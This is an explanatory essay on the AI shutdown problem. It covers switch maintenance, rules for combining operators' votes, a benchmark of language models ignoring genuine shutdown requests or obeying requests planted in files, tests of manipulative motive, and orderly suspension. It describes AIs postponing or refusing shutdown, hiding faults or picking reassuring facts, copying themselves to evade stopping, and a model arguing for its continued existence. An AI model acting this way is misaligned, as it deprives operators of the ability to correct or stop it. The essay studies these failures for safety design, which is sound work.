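Nobody can observe the undisturbed decision either, so the AI has to estimate it, which raises the same problem as forecasts. If the engineers press the switch and the AI concludes they did so only because one of its tests made an alarming noise, the rule gives it a reason to keep running. A designer could avoid this by using the undisturbed decision only to judge the AI's attempts at influence, and treating every press by the operators as an order to stop.

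### Repair, report or do nothing

In the example without the foundation bonus, the AI repairs its switch, but it is less clear whether designers should want this. Soares and colleagues count repairing or reporting a broken switch as part of corrigibility. Yudkowsky counts building an AI that wants the switch to exist, and restores it after damage, among the harder versions of the shutdown problem.

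Doing nothing is a poor choice if the AI knows that the switch is broken, because the engineers still rely on it. But an AI that repairs its own switch creates other risks. The engineers may have disconnected the old switch on purpose to install a better one, and an AI determined to preserve the old switch might undo their work or keep the electrician away. The AI also needs access to the wiring to make repairs, which would let it disable the switch.

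Reporting the fault avoids most of these risks. It may even solve the problem, because a switch is any channel through which the operators can tell the AI to stop. If the AI tells the engineers that the lever has jammed and asks whether they want it to stop, answering "yes" counts as pressing the switch. Reporting fails if the AI can't reach anyone or if the danger leaves no time for an answer. Operators could authorize repairs in advance for those cases. For ordinary faults, reporting first and repairing on request seems the better default.

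Soares and colleagues also leave open how much time and effort the AI should spend on keeping itself able to shut down. They say it shouldn't do so "at all costs", because it might then spend valuable resources checking again and again that it could shut down if asked. The costs in the jammed-switch example show why. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the switch has an undetected fault and a 10 percent chance that the engineers will want to use it today. An unrepaired fault would have an expected cost of 10, and repairing it would cost 5, so finding a fault saves 5. A test that is sure to find any fault is therefore worth up to 0.05, and the AI should run it if it costs 0.02. If the switch passes and the chance of a fault drops to 1 in 10,000, a second test is worth only 0.0005, so the AI should go back to work. If a mismatch had unlimited cost, any remaining doubt would justify another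 test.

At the other extreme, Soares and colleagues prove that one AI designed to be indifferent to whether the switch is pressed would not make even the smallest sacrifice to keep its machinery responsive to the switch. A finite penalty for a mismatch avoids both extremes, but a valuable enough task can outweigh it, as the foundation did. The operators could instead set a budget for maintaining the switch and require the AI to report any fault that would cost more to fix.

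### Who counts as an operator?

If the two engineers disagree about whether to stop the AI, there is no joint decision to track until someone has set a rule for combining their choices. Suppose a site has three operators, who each independently call for a stop with probability 0.8 when one is warranted and 0.1 when it isn't. If any one of them can stop the AI, they fail to stop it in 0.8 percent of the cases where they should, and stop it in 27.1 percent of the cases where they shouldn't. Under majority rule, the figures are 10.4 and 2.8 percent. If all three must agree, the figures are 48.8 and 0.1 percent.

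These are mistakes in the decision, and they can happen even if the AI tracks any of the three rules perfectly. The operators have to choose the rule beforehand, because an AI that could choose might pick whichever one kept it running. Since the operators can usually restart a suspended AI, they have some reason to let any one of them stop it and to require wider agreement before it starts again.

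Coercion is harder to handle. Someone might force an engineer to press the switch, or force her not to. If the AI can disregard a press because it believes she was coerced, it could use that excuse to ignore almost any unwelcome press. Stopping is usually safer, since the main harm is an interruption. It may not be safe if the attacker wants the site unattended, so the engineers might agree on a duress code or require a second person to confirm. When an attacker prevents her from pressing the switch, the AI sees nothing unusual. Requiring the operators to confirm periodically that the AI may continue would help, but the AI would also stop whenever someone forgot.

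Even operators whose authority is undisputed can make harmful requests. Carey and Everitt say designers must then limit the user's control, and suggest that a democratic process might be a better way to control the system. They add that such a process can also produce inappropriate requests.

Digital signatures partly solve the problem of impersonation. An operator can sign a shutdown request with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone signed the request with the operator's key, but not that the signer was the operator, that she acted freely, or that her colleagues agreed.

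### How often do current models make the two errors?

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, looked for both errors in current language models. They cut off recorded histories of AI agents working on software, inserted a shutdown request, and let the tested model respond. The histories came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real programs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks carried out by typing commands), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each source, seven models, six versions of the request and ten positions for it in the history, for a total of 63,000 tests. Some requests only told the model to stop, while others gave a reason, such as a production failure, a canceled task or a nearly exhausted budget.

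All the requests in these tests were genuine and signed. The instructions identified the trusted operator's key and gave the model four options: stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a signature check. The model could stop without checking the signature. The researchers classed a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue the task. The non-compliance rate was 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent in all three settings.

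These rates exclude responses in which the model neither stopped nor did any work, such as empty or badly formatted replies. On Terminal-Bench, such replies made up another 6 percent of responses, so 9.7 percent of genuine requests produced no registered stop. Operators who receive a badly formatted reply can't be sure that the AI has stopped, even though the reply isn't resistance.

Models sometimes failed to comply even after checking the signature. On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one benchmark test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its completed fix was still "unsubmitted". On Terminal-Bench, Qwen was non-compliant in 1.8 percent of cases after a successful check and 28.7 percent of cases without one. This doesn't show that checking made Qwen comply, because Qwen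 chose when to check.

The models' stated reasons suggest that the missed stops have several causes. On Terminal-Bench, the models called the request suspicious in 38.6 percent of non-compliant responses. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the check that could have resolved the suspicion. On SWE-chat, the models put the task first in 25.8 percent of non-compliant responses, which fits Schlatter and colleagues' finding that models tend to finish their tasks. In another 18.5 percent, the models agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion about the options than resistance.

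The researchers also tested the models without any trusted operator, signature or means of checking. In another test, they hid 32 shutdown requests per model in files and data that the model read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The model was supposed to keep working because these requests didn't come from an operator. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Non-compliant, with checks | No registered stop, with checks | No registered stop, without checks | Stopped by planted requests |
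|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues report that Fable 5's non-compliance rose from 0 to 23 percent when they removed the checks, and Qwen's from 11.7 to 47.5 percent. However, they scored the two experiments differently. Without the checks, they counted every response that didn't register a stop as non-compliant, including kinds of response they had left out when the checks were in place. Counting all failures to stop in both experiments gives smaller but still large increases, from 6.1 to 23 percent for Fable 5 and from 26.1 to 47.5 percent for Qwen.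 DeepSeek's failures fell from 28.5 to 6.7 percent. On SWE-bench, no model did better without the checks, and DeepSeek's failures rose from 12.4 to 16 percent. Removing the protocol also removed the reminder that the request was signed, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the signature check.

The planted requests caused unauthorized stops in six of the seven models. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents unable to verify a request's origin tend to avoid one error by making the other. Gemini stopped for most planted requests and rarely missed a genuine one, while Qwen ignored every planted request and nearly half of the genuine ones. The trade-off looks weaker for requests with the same wording. All the planted requests announced an emergency halt by a human overseer. When that message arrived as a direct, unsigned request, Kimi and DeepSeek stopped every time, but each stopped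 for only 5 of the 32 planted copies. They may have treated the request's location as evidence of who sent it.

The experiments don't test whether signature checks reduce both errors, because the models could check signatures only in runs where every request was genuine. They had no way to check planted requests. A check also gives no protection if the model stops without using it. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a verification in only 6.9 percent of its Terminal-Bench responses and stopped almost every time, so a forged request might well have stopped it too.

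The tests replayed recorded work and blocked the models' commands, so they measured what a model chose to do, not whether a running system shut down. All the tasks involved software. Two other language models that judged the transcripts found the benchmark versions easy to recognize as tests but rated the SWE-chat versions about as test-like as transcripts from real use. Because the researchers inserted the shutdown requests themselves, the models had no opportunity to prevent them. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operators into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

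## How can the AI inform its operators without steering their decision?

Almost everything a useful AI does changes the chance that its operators will press its shutdown switch. Good work gives them less reason to press it, while they may have more reason to after the AI honestly reports a mistake. Staying silent also affects their decision. An AI that had to leave the chance of a press unchanged could therefore neither do good work nor report its mistakes.

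This is why non-influence restricts the AI's motives rather than its effects. Nobody can observe a motive directly, so a designer needs a way to test for one.

### Testing for a motive

One test looks at what the AI will give up. Soares and colleagues use it in their model of manipulation. Let v_N(a) be the value of an act a by the normal goal if nobody presses the switch. Compare a default act a₀ with another act a₁ for which

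v_N(a₁) < v_N(a₀) and P(press | a₁) < P(press | a₀).

The act a₁ serves the agent's normal goal less well but makes a press of the shutdown switch less likely. An agent that prefers a₁ seems to be giving up some of its normal goal to keep the switch unpressed. If a₁ makes a press more likely instead, the agent seems to be giving up some of that goal to get the switch pressed.

Another test is whether the AI would act the same way if the act had no effect on the switch. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the general form of this test. An agent intends an outcome if another act would be just as good for the agent once that act was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but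 he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended the payment, while the loss of the car was a side effect that he foresaw.

Suppose the building-site AI finds a fault in its own load calculations. If it reports the fault, it loses time worth 1 unit of utility, and the chance that its operators press the shutdown switch rises from 5 to 60 percent. The table compares three AIs with different motives.

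| What the AI cares about | Value of reporting if it changes the chance of a press | Value of reporting if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 3 from making a required report, and is indifferent to a press | +2 | +2 |
| Gains 10 from a press and nothing from the report | +4.5 | −1 |
| Gains 3 from the report but loses 10 from a press | −3.5 | +2 |

The first AI reports the fault either way. The second reports it only to get itself stopped, and the third hides it only to keep running. The second test separates them correctly. The cost test can mislead an observer, because the first two AIs both give up a unit of time and make a press more likely. Soares and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that an agent might take extra trouble to build a sub-agent that obeys the switch, which might reassure its programmers without any manipulation.

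A fourth AI might report the fault because it wants the engineers to stop it if the fault is serious and let it continue if the fault is minor. It would have no reason to report if the report couldn't affect their decision, so it fails the second test despite its honesty. Unlike the AI that simply wants to be stopped, it would report good news just as readily. But it wants the engineers to reach the decision it considers right, so it has a reason to exaggerate if a plain report leaves them undecided. A designer can avoid this by making the AI care about reporting accurately and leaving the engineers' decision out of its goals. Penalizing missing reports would be safer than rewarding each report, because an AI rewarded for each one could gain by creating faults to report.

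Choosing which facts to mention is a harder case because the AI may lose nothing by favoring some over others. Suppose it knows twenty relevant facts and the engineers have time for three. If it mentions the three most reassuring, there is a 10 percent chance that the engineers press the switch. If it mentions the three most worrying, the chance is 50 percent. An AI with only a slight preference for running can choose the reassuring ones, and checking what it gave up to influence the engineers may not reveal its motive. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out a similar gap in its own method, which gives an agent no strict reason to avoid blocking a shutdown request when it loses nothing by blocking. Its remedy is to ensure that the agent always loses at least a little by interfering, which is hard to arrange when the choice is between two facts that take equally long to state.

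The second test still works here, because we can ask whether the AI would choose the same three facts if its choice didn't affect the chance of a press. An AI that follows a rule from its engineers, such as giving the three facts that matter most for safety, would choose the same ones, but an AI that searches for the most effective message might not. Arbital's *Corrigibility* lists the related open problem of how an AI can describe the predicted results of its actions to a user without searching for the most effective message.

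Suppose the AI designs the pumps that keep groundwater out of the excavation, and only the AI can operate them. If the engineers stop the AI, the pit floods. The AI might have chosen this design because it was cheaper than one the crew could run, in which case it would have made the same choice even if both designs left the engineers equally likely to press the shutdown switch. Or this design might have been more expensive, and the AI chose it because it would make the engineers hesitate to press the switch. The AI fails the tests only in the second case, but stopping it floods the pit in both. Non-influence alone doesn't protect the engineers from an AI that becomes indispensable by accident.

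*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a stricter condition. A goal is corrigible if the best actions would always stay the same were the goal guaranteed to survive every authorized update, including a shutdown. This excludes an AI that hides faults to avoid shutdown, since it would have no need to hide them if shutdown requests did nothing. It also seems to exclude an AI that runs a crane and keeps a space clear on the ground in case someone presses the shutdown switch and it has to set down its load. That AI is preparing for a shutdown without trying to influence whether one happens, and its operators would probably want it to prepare.

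### Why a penalty leaves the motive in place

A designer might instead define manipulation and subtract utility whenever the AI manipulates someone. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion: persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments, often covertly. *CogManip* (2026) lists 15 manipulation strategies in three groups: distorting or concealing information, exploiting emotions, and strategic deception, such as appearing to concede something so that the user becomes less vigilant.

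These definitions don't settle what to do about the AI with twenty facts. Each reassuring fact is a reason the engineers can evaluate, but they can't evaluate the facts the AI left out. The AI has concealed information in some sense, but so has anyone who writes a short report. Penalizing every omission would make the AI useless, but it could still make any omissions that aren't penalized.

Suppose the AI gains 10 from continuing to run, and the engineers will press the switch with probability 0.6 if they hear a full and timely account of a fault. A lie would reduce the probability to 0.05 and gain the AI 5.5, so the designer adds a penalty of 20 for lying. The AI then tells the engineers only reassuring truths, which reduces the probability to 0.25 and gains it 3.5. The designer penalizes that too, so the AI gives a full account at the end of a long shift, when the engineers are too tired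 to take it in. This reduces the probability to 0.45 and gains the AI 1.5.

Arbital calls this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. Each new penalty rules out one way of getting what the AI wants, so the AI looks for the closest alternative that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues object to the AI running such a search at all, even if it finds nothing.

*Corrigibility Transformation* shows the same pattern in a simple grid. To reach its target, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere in the grid disables these requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designer penalizes refusal, the agent first detours to press the button. If the designer instead rewards the agent for accepting shutdown, it loops back to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

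Penalties can still help as a partial measure. In the example with the engineers, they reduced the AI's effect on the chance of a press from 55 percentage points to 15. If the AI had also lost 2 units for delaying the report, it would have gained nothing by the delay and reported on time. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, penalties could work in its grid, where a designer can list both ways of avoiding shutdown, but probably no one could make a complete list for a more capable AI, which might notice possibilities that people had missed.

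The argument for penalties is stronger when they are used in training, because training can change an agent's goal, whereas Soares and colleagues consider adding a penalty to an agent whose goal is fixed. Clark describes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance in training could plausibly make corrigibility "a stable attractor", a disposition that training leads toward and then tends to preserve. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thornley thinks it would be difficult to train agents specifically to dislike manipulating their switches. Thorstad replies that agents need this training only if they are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

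Much depends on whether training removes the model's motive to influence its operators or teaches it which kinds of influence go unpunished. Researchers could try to tell which happened by measuring the model's methods separately from its effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both how readily models use manipulative methods and how much they change participants' beliefs and behavior, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. If a penalty made the recognized methods rarer but the model influenced people just as much, the model might have found manipulative methods that the definition missed. It might also have found better arguments, so someone would have to examine what it said.

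### Carey and Everitt's three conditions

Carey and Everitt take a different approach, with conditions on how the AI behaves and what happens to the human. Besides the request, the AI's response and the shutdown itself, their model includes an earlier act by the AI, which can influence the request, and a number U for how well off the human ends up. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

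- **Obedience.** The AI and its sub-agents shut down whenever the human requests it, as the discussion of tracking explained.
- **Vigilance.** The AI ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information available to them, they would expect to be worse off if it continued. The human may also request shutdown when it isn't necessary.
- **Caution.** Shutting the AI down doesn't leave the human worse off than a neutral level, which the model sets at zero. In symbols, E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0, where S = 0 again means that the AI has shut down.

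Together these conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. When shutdown is better for the human than continuing, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient AI complies. When continuing is at least as good as shutdown, the human does at least as well as under shutdown whether or not they request it. The human can therefore expect to do at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and caution ensures that the expected utility of always shutting down is at least zero.

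The third condition, caution, covers the pump example. Suppose the AI's work leaves the engineers 20 units worse off, but stopping it would flood the pit and leave them 50 units worse off. Vigilant engineers don't press the switch, since −20 is better than −50, so the AI receives no shutdown request to obey. The policy satisfies the first two conditions even though it does harm, but it isn't cautious. Caution applies whatever the AI's reason for making itself indispensable, so it also covers the design that the AI chose because it was cheaper.

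The AI might still manipulate the engineers by influencing their mood, their preferences, or their instructions about things other than shutdown. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. The benefits outweigh the harm, so a vigilant human has no reason to stop it. An AI could even manipulate people into being vigilant, for instance by frightening the engineers into checking its work.

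Carey and Everitt say that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. But their definition of vigilance seems to allow some withholding, because it depends on what the human knows. Suppose a day's work is worth 10 if the foundation is sound and −50 if it has a crack, which happens one day in ten, and stopping is worth 0. If the AI never mentions cracks, the engineers can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 from letting it continue, so they count as vigilant even if they never stop it. With honest reports, they would stop it on the days with a crack and could expect 9. An obedient AI that hides every crack therefore meets all three conditions, and the guarantee holds, but hiding the cracks changes the engineers' decision and loses them an average of 5 units a day.

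The guarantee concerns only whether the human benefits overall. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues that benefit and corrigibility are logically independent, so an AI may produce good results without responding to human intervention, or vice versa.

Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that the conditions are hard to apply. They propose an algorithm that pursues any goal subject to all three conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could build an AI to maximize it and would need a switch much less. Carey and Everitt suggest approximate methods instead. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, or the AI could explain its consequences in detail. For caution, designers could favor actions with small or reversible effects. It is unclear whether such methods are close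 enough, because the theorem requires the human to be vigilant with probability one.

### Inferring intent from behavior

Soares and colleagues originally required that the AI not *attempt* to manipulate anyone. Carey and Everitt say that formalizing this directly would probably require a definition of intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gave one in 2018, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapted it to settings with several agents. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome only if it is the best outcome its act could produce.

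Ward and colleagues object to that condition with the example of a recommendation algorithm that tries to maximize viewing time. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the algorithm. The earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when they fall asleep, which it can't influence, and not when it shows them addictive videos. Ward and colleagues replace the condition with a comparison between the policy π that the agent follows and an alternative π′:

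E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcomes in Y fixed as they would be under π].

If this holds, securing the outcomes in Y was reason enough to choose π over π′. The set Y must be as small as possible, so that it doesn't include side effects. It can contain several outcomes because an agent may have more than one reason to act. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Guaranteeing one of the three benefits whether or not she gives might not stop her from giving, but guaranteeing all three would. She therefore intended all three, but not the mailing list. Similarly, an AI might report a fault both to complete a required log and to get itself stopped. It might still report the fault if the press were guaranteed, so a test that fixed only the press would miss its aim of completing the log.

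Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends only outcomes it believes it can affect. That is reasonable for judging an act, but non-influence also requires that the AI have no motive to influence its operators. An AI that wants its shutdown switch pressed but believes it can't reach the engineers doesn't intend the press in this sense, yet it may try to influence them as soon as it gets the chance. Testers would have to look for the motive in situations where the AI could act on it.

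Their definition also has a behavioral version that doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs or goals. Testers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behavior. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this definition, it had intended to get the user an ambulance.

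The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach them, but the extra sentence may have made the request look more dangerous. A test involving the shutdown switch could fail for a similar reason. If the testers tell the AI that the engineers will press the switch regardless of what it says, the AI may conclude that they already know about the fault and that a report is unnecessary. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral and original definitions agree if the agent chooses optimally in every altered situation and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. Current language models meet these conditions approximately at best, and the GPT-4 exchanges are illustrations rather than a systematic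 experiment.

An AI could pass a perfect test of intent and still manipulate its operators. Carey and Everitt describe an AI that satisfies non-influence, meaning it has no motive to affect the shutdown request, but manipulates the human anyway because manipulation earns it more of its normal reward. As a side effect, the human's judgment suffers and they sometimes fail to request a shutdown they need. Their expected utility is −1/4, which is no better than shutting the AI down. A chatbot that keeps people talking by flattering them might be an example of such an AI. Operators therefore need an AI that doesn't care what they decide and also protects their ability to judge it.

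### Should an AI ever encourage its own shutdown?

In Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, the agent must not try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Thorstad also forbids preventing shutdown requests, but he allows causing them, because he doesn't assume it would be bad for an AI to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

The ban on causing a press of the shutdown switch is mainly meant to keep the AI from doing harm to provoke its operators into stopping it, and to leave the decision about when to stop with them. Thorstad argues that a shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so many agents would come to favor their own shutdown after receiving one. If one engineer calls for a stop and another is undecided, an AI that has come to favor shutdown has a reason to pressure the undecided one.

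An honest warning avoids much of the disagreement. Suppose the AI discovers that its pumps are drawing water from under a neighboring school, which could collapse by evening. It tells the engineers what it has found, how sure it is, and what it expects to happen if they stop it or let it continue. They will almost certainly press the switch. Thornley's requirement allows the warning because it applies to what the AI *tries* to do, and an AI that cares about accurate reporting would give the same warning even if it had no effect on the decision. Arbital's account of corrigibility would also forbid the AI to deceive its operators about a fault that might lead them to modify it.

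If the engineers ask whether they should stop it, the AI can say yes and explain why. Refusing to answer would withhold something they want to know. The AI can also correct them if they have misunderstood the warning, and tell them anything new it learns. But once they have understood and decided to continue, repeating the warning every five minutes would give them no new information and would influence their decision mainly by wearing them down.

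Thorstad's version would allow the AI to keep pressing them, which could save the school if the AI is right. But the AI may be wrong. Suppose a disaster like this threatens on one day in 1,000. The AI detects 99 percent of them but raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the other days. Over 1,000 days, it would raise about one true alarm and 20 false ones, so about 95 percent of its alarms would be false. The engineers might still choose to stop for every alarm, since losing a day is much less bad than a school collapsing. They can make that choice themselves if the warning includes the false-alarm rate.

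A warning isn't enough if the AI can't reach anyone in time. It could turn off the pumps and let the pit flood while it kept trying to contact the engineers, which would protect the school without a shutdown. That won't work if the danger comes from the AI running, for instance because an intruder is taking control of it. The engineers could prepare for this by telling the AI to suspend itself under specified conditions if nobody answers within ten minutes. If they haven't, an AI that strictly avoids causing its own shutdown will keep running, and in that case Thorstad's version is safer.

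## What should the AI do once the switch is pressed?

Once the switch is pressed, the AI should suspend itself in an orderly way, by winding down its activities, saving its state and stopping. Saving and stopping are easier, because ordinary computers do both every day. Winding down is harder, because the AI has to keep acting for a while after its operators have told it to stop.

### What suspension saves

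Suspending an AI would be like hibernating a laptop, which copies its working memory to disk and turns off. When someone turns it on again, it reads the copy back and continues from the same point. For a language model that runs a building site, the saved state would include its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) and a record of the current task, with its instructions, notes, plans and a list of everything it has set running. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* adds the log files, which the engineers would need to find out what had gone wrong.

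| | Weights | Record of the current task | Machinery the AI controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Orderly suspension** | Survive | Survives | The AI makes it safe first |
| **Sudden power cut** | Survive if already on disk | Lost since the last save | Stops or runs on, depending on its design |
| **Deletion** | Gone | Gone | Depends on what the AI did beforehand |

The world keeps changing while the AI is off, and the AI's saved state doesn't include those changes. *Swap suspend*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns of a small version of this problem, in which files on a USB drive may be lost when the computer resumes, as though someone had unplugged the drive. An AI that resumes after a week may find that the crane has moved and the engineers have changed the plans, so it should check the site before it touches anything.

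Operators lose less from a mistaken press if they can undo the stop. Suppose the engineers suspect that the AI has miscalculated the foundation. If they are right and let it continue, they lose 100. If they lose 2 by suspending it, whether or not they are right, they should press the switch whenever the chance of an error is above 2 percent. If stopping the AI destroyed it, and they lost 40 by replacing it, they should press the switch only if the chance was above 40 percent.

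Suspension also limits the damage an impostor can do. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If the agent had only suspended itself, its owner would have lost some time but kept the files.

### Would the AI care whether anyone restarts it?

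The AI has less reason to resist a press if it expects its operators to restart it. Suppose finishing the foundation is worth 200 to the AI. It loses all 200 if it is stopped permanently, but if there is a 90 percent chance that it can finish later, its expected loss is only 20.

The possibility of a restart can also give the AI new reasons to influence the switch. An AI that loses 1 unit for each rainy day it spends running, and nothing for days when it is off, would gain by getting someone to shut it down until the weather improves. An AI that wants a restart has a reason to leave its work so that nobody else can finish it, or to write a flattering log. The engineers might also change its goals while it is off, which could be worse by its present goals than never restarting. The suspend goal should therefore place no value on either restarting or staying off. This addresses the AI's behavior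 after a press, but its motives beforehand depend on how the designer combines the suspend goal with the normal one.

Developers face a related question when they retire a model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists, so it can make a retired model available again. Its reasons include the interests of users and researchers, and the more speculative possibility that models have preferences that matter morally.

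Safety is another reason to keep a model's weights after shutdown. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it behaved in more worrying ways when it had no other options. Keeping the weights may help if a model objects to disappearing. However, Claude objected more strongly when its replacement did not share its values, and keeping the old weights would not change what the replacement did. In a Google DeepMind test, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown even after learning that it would be wiped, which also suggests that a promise of preservation would matter more for some models than for others.

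Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It did not commit to doing the same for every model, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It still hopes to make past models public again at some point, according to its documentation page *Model deprecations*. In November 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post suggested restarting old models from time to time to better serve their self-preservation.

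Suspending an AI involves preserving more than its weights. A company can use a retired model's weights to run it again, but they don't contain the half-finished plans of a particular agent that was using the model.

### Why "shut down" is hard to write as a goal

In their simplest model, Soares and colleagues assume that someone can say which final actions count as shutting down. If Sh(a₂) means that the final action a₂ is one of these, the suspend goal is

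U_S = c_high if Sh(a₂); U_S = c_low otherwise,

where c_high is greater than c_low. This formula ignores everything the AI did before its final action. An AI that has built a second AI without a switch still scores c_high when its own computer turns off. Once Soares and colleagues allow for sub-agents, they therefore make U_S depend on the AI's earlier actions too, though they leave open how to write such a function.

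A designer might instead score the AI on how likely it is to stay off. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will restart it by accident. Leaving a small program to guard the power switch reduces that to 1 in 10,000, and seizing the local power station reduces it to 1 in a million. Each step raises the score, and the goal doesn't penalize any of them. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case where the AI leaves behind a hidden copy that takes over all the matter in the universe to make sure the original stays off. Even the small guard program would defeat the purpose of suspension, because operators who had pressed the switch by mistake couldn't restart the AI.

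Giving every outcome the same utility would remove the motive to guard the switch, but it would also remove any reason to shut down. Arbital points out that such a goal doesn't determine what the AI does. Its internal systems might keep doing what they were already doing, and the resulting behavior could be coherent and harmful.

A comment on the Arbital page proposes that the designer write a routine that switches off the power. The AI's goal would be to have a greater than 99.999 percent chance of running this routine. Above that threshold, the AI gains nothing from more certainty. It also has no reason to prevent a restart, because its goal is to run the routine, not to stay off. But the comment acknowledges that the AI might copy itself first. The goal is fully satisfied when the original runs the routine, even if the copy is still working elsewhere.

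Arbital's test for any solution is that the goal must produce harmless behavior after a press in an AI that would be highly effective if it had a different goal. Harmlessness alone is not enough, because a rock also does nothing harmful after a press. The AI should also shut down safely even if it could bring about any other outcome in a single action.

Physical work makes the goal even harder to specify. Soares and colleagues consider an AI that has begun to construct a building. Letting go of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but having to take down everything it has started would keep parts of the AI active for hours or days. They also warn that any rule requiring the AI to dispose of dangerous materials is open to *perverse instantiation*, Bostrom's term for an outcome that meets the wording of a goal but violates its intention. For example, an AI that must remove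 every hazard before stopping could decide that an unfinished wall is a hazard and finish the building to remove it.

### A press at a chemical plant

Perez uses chemical plants to show why some machines need to shut down in a fixed order. Their equipment keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.

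Suppose an AI runs a resin factory with three sub-agents. A cooling agent keeps the reactor from overheating. An unloading agent is pumping solvent from a delivery tanker into a storage tank. A purchasing agent has scheduled several orders to go out at midnight. At two o'clock the operators press the switch.

If everything halts instantly, the AI has no time to do anything it shouldn't. But a reactor it was controlling would begin to heat up, and a tank may overflow if the pump filling it keeps running. Orders the AI had already scheduled may also go out at midnight, because the scheduling service runs on another company's computers.

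With a fixed limit of thirty minutes, the plant could stop in this order:

1. The purchasing agent cancels the midnight orders and loses access to the plant's accounts.
2. The unloading agent stops the pump, closes the valves and tells the driver to disconnect the hose.
3. The cooling agent brings the reactor down to a temperature at which the reaction can't run away.
4. The plant's ordinary control system, which the AI didn't write, takes over the cooling. An operator confirms that it works.
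5. The sub-agents and then the main AI save their state and stop.
6. At half past two, a timer outside the AI's control cuts off any access that remains, even if the earlier steps are incomplete.

The operators lose a batch of resin, and the AI has half an hour in which it could send messages, copy itself or alter records. They can reduce that risk by allowing only the actions on an agreed list during the wind-down.

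Full reversal would require the AI to pump the solvent back into the tanker, recall resin that customers have already bought, and dismantle the pipes it has installed. Some of this is impossible, since nobody can easily turn resin back into its ingredients, and handling the chemicals again would create new dangers. Reversal would also leave the AI in control for days, and the AI could prolong the work by finding more to undo.

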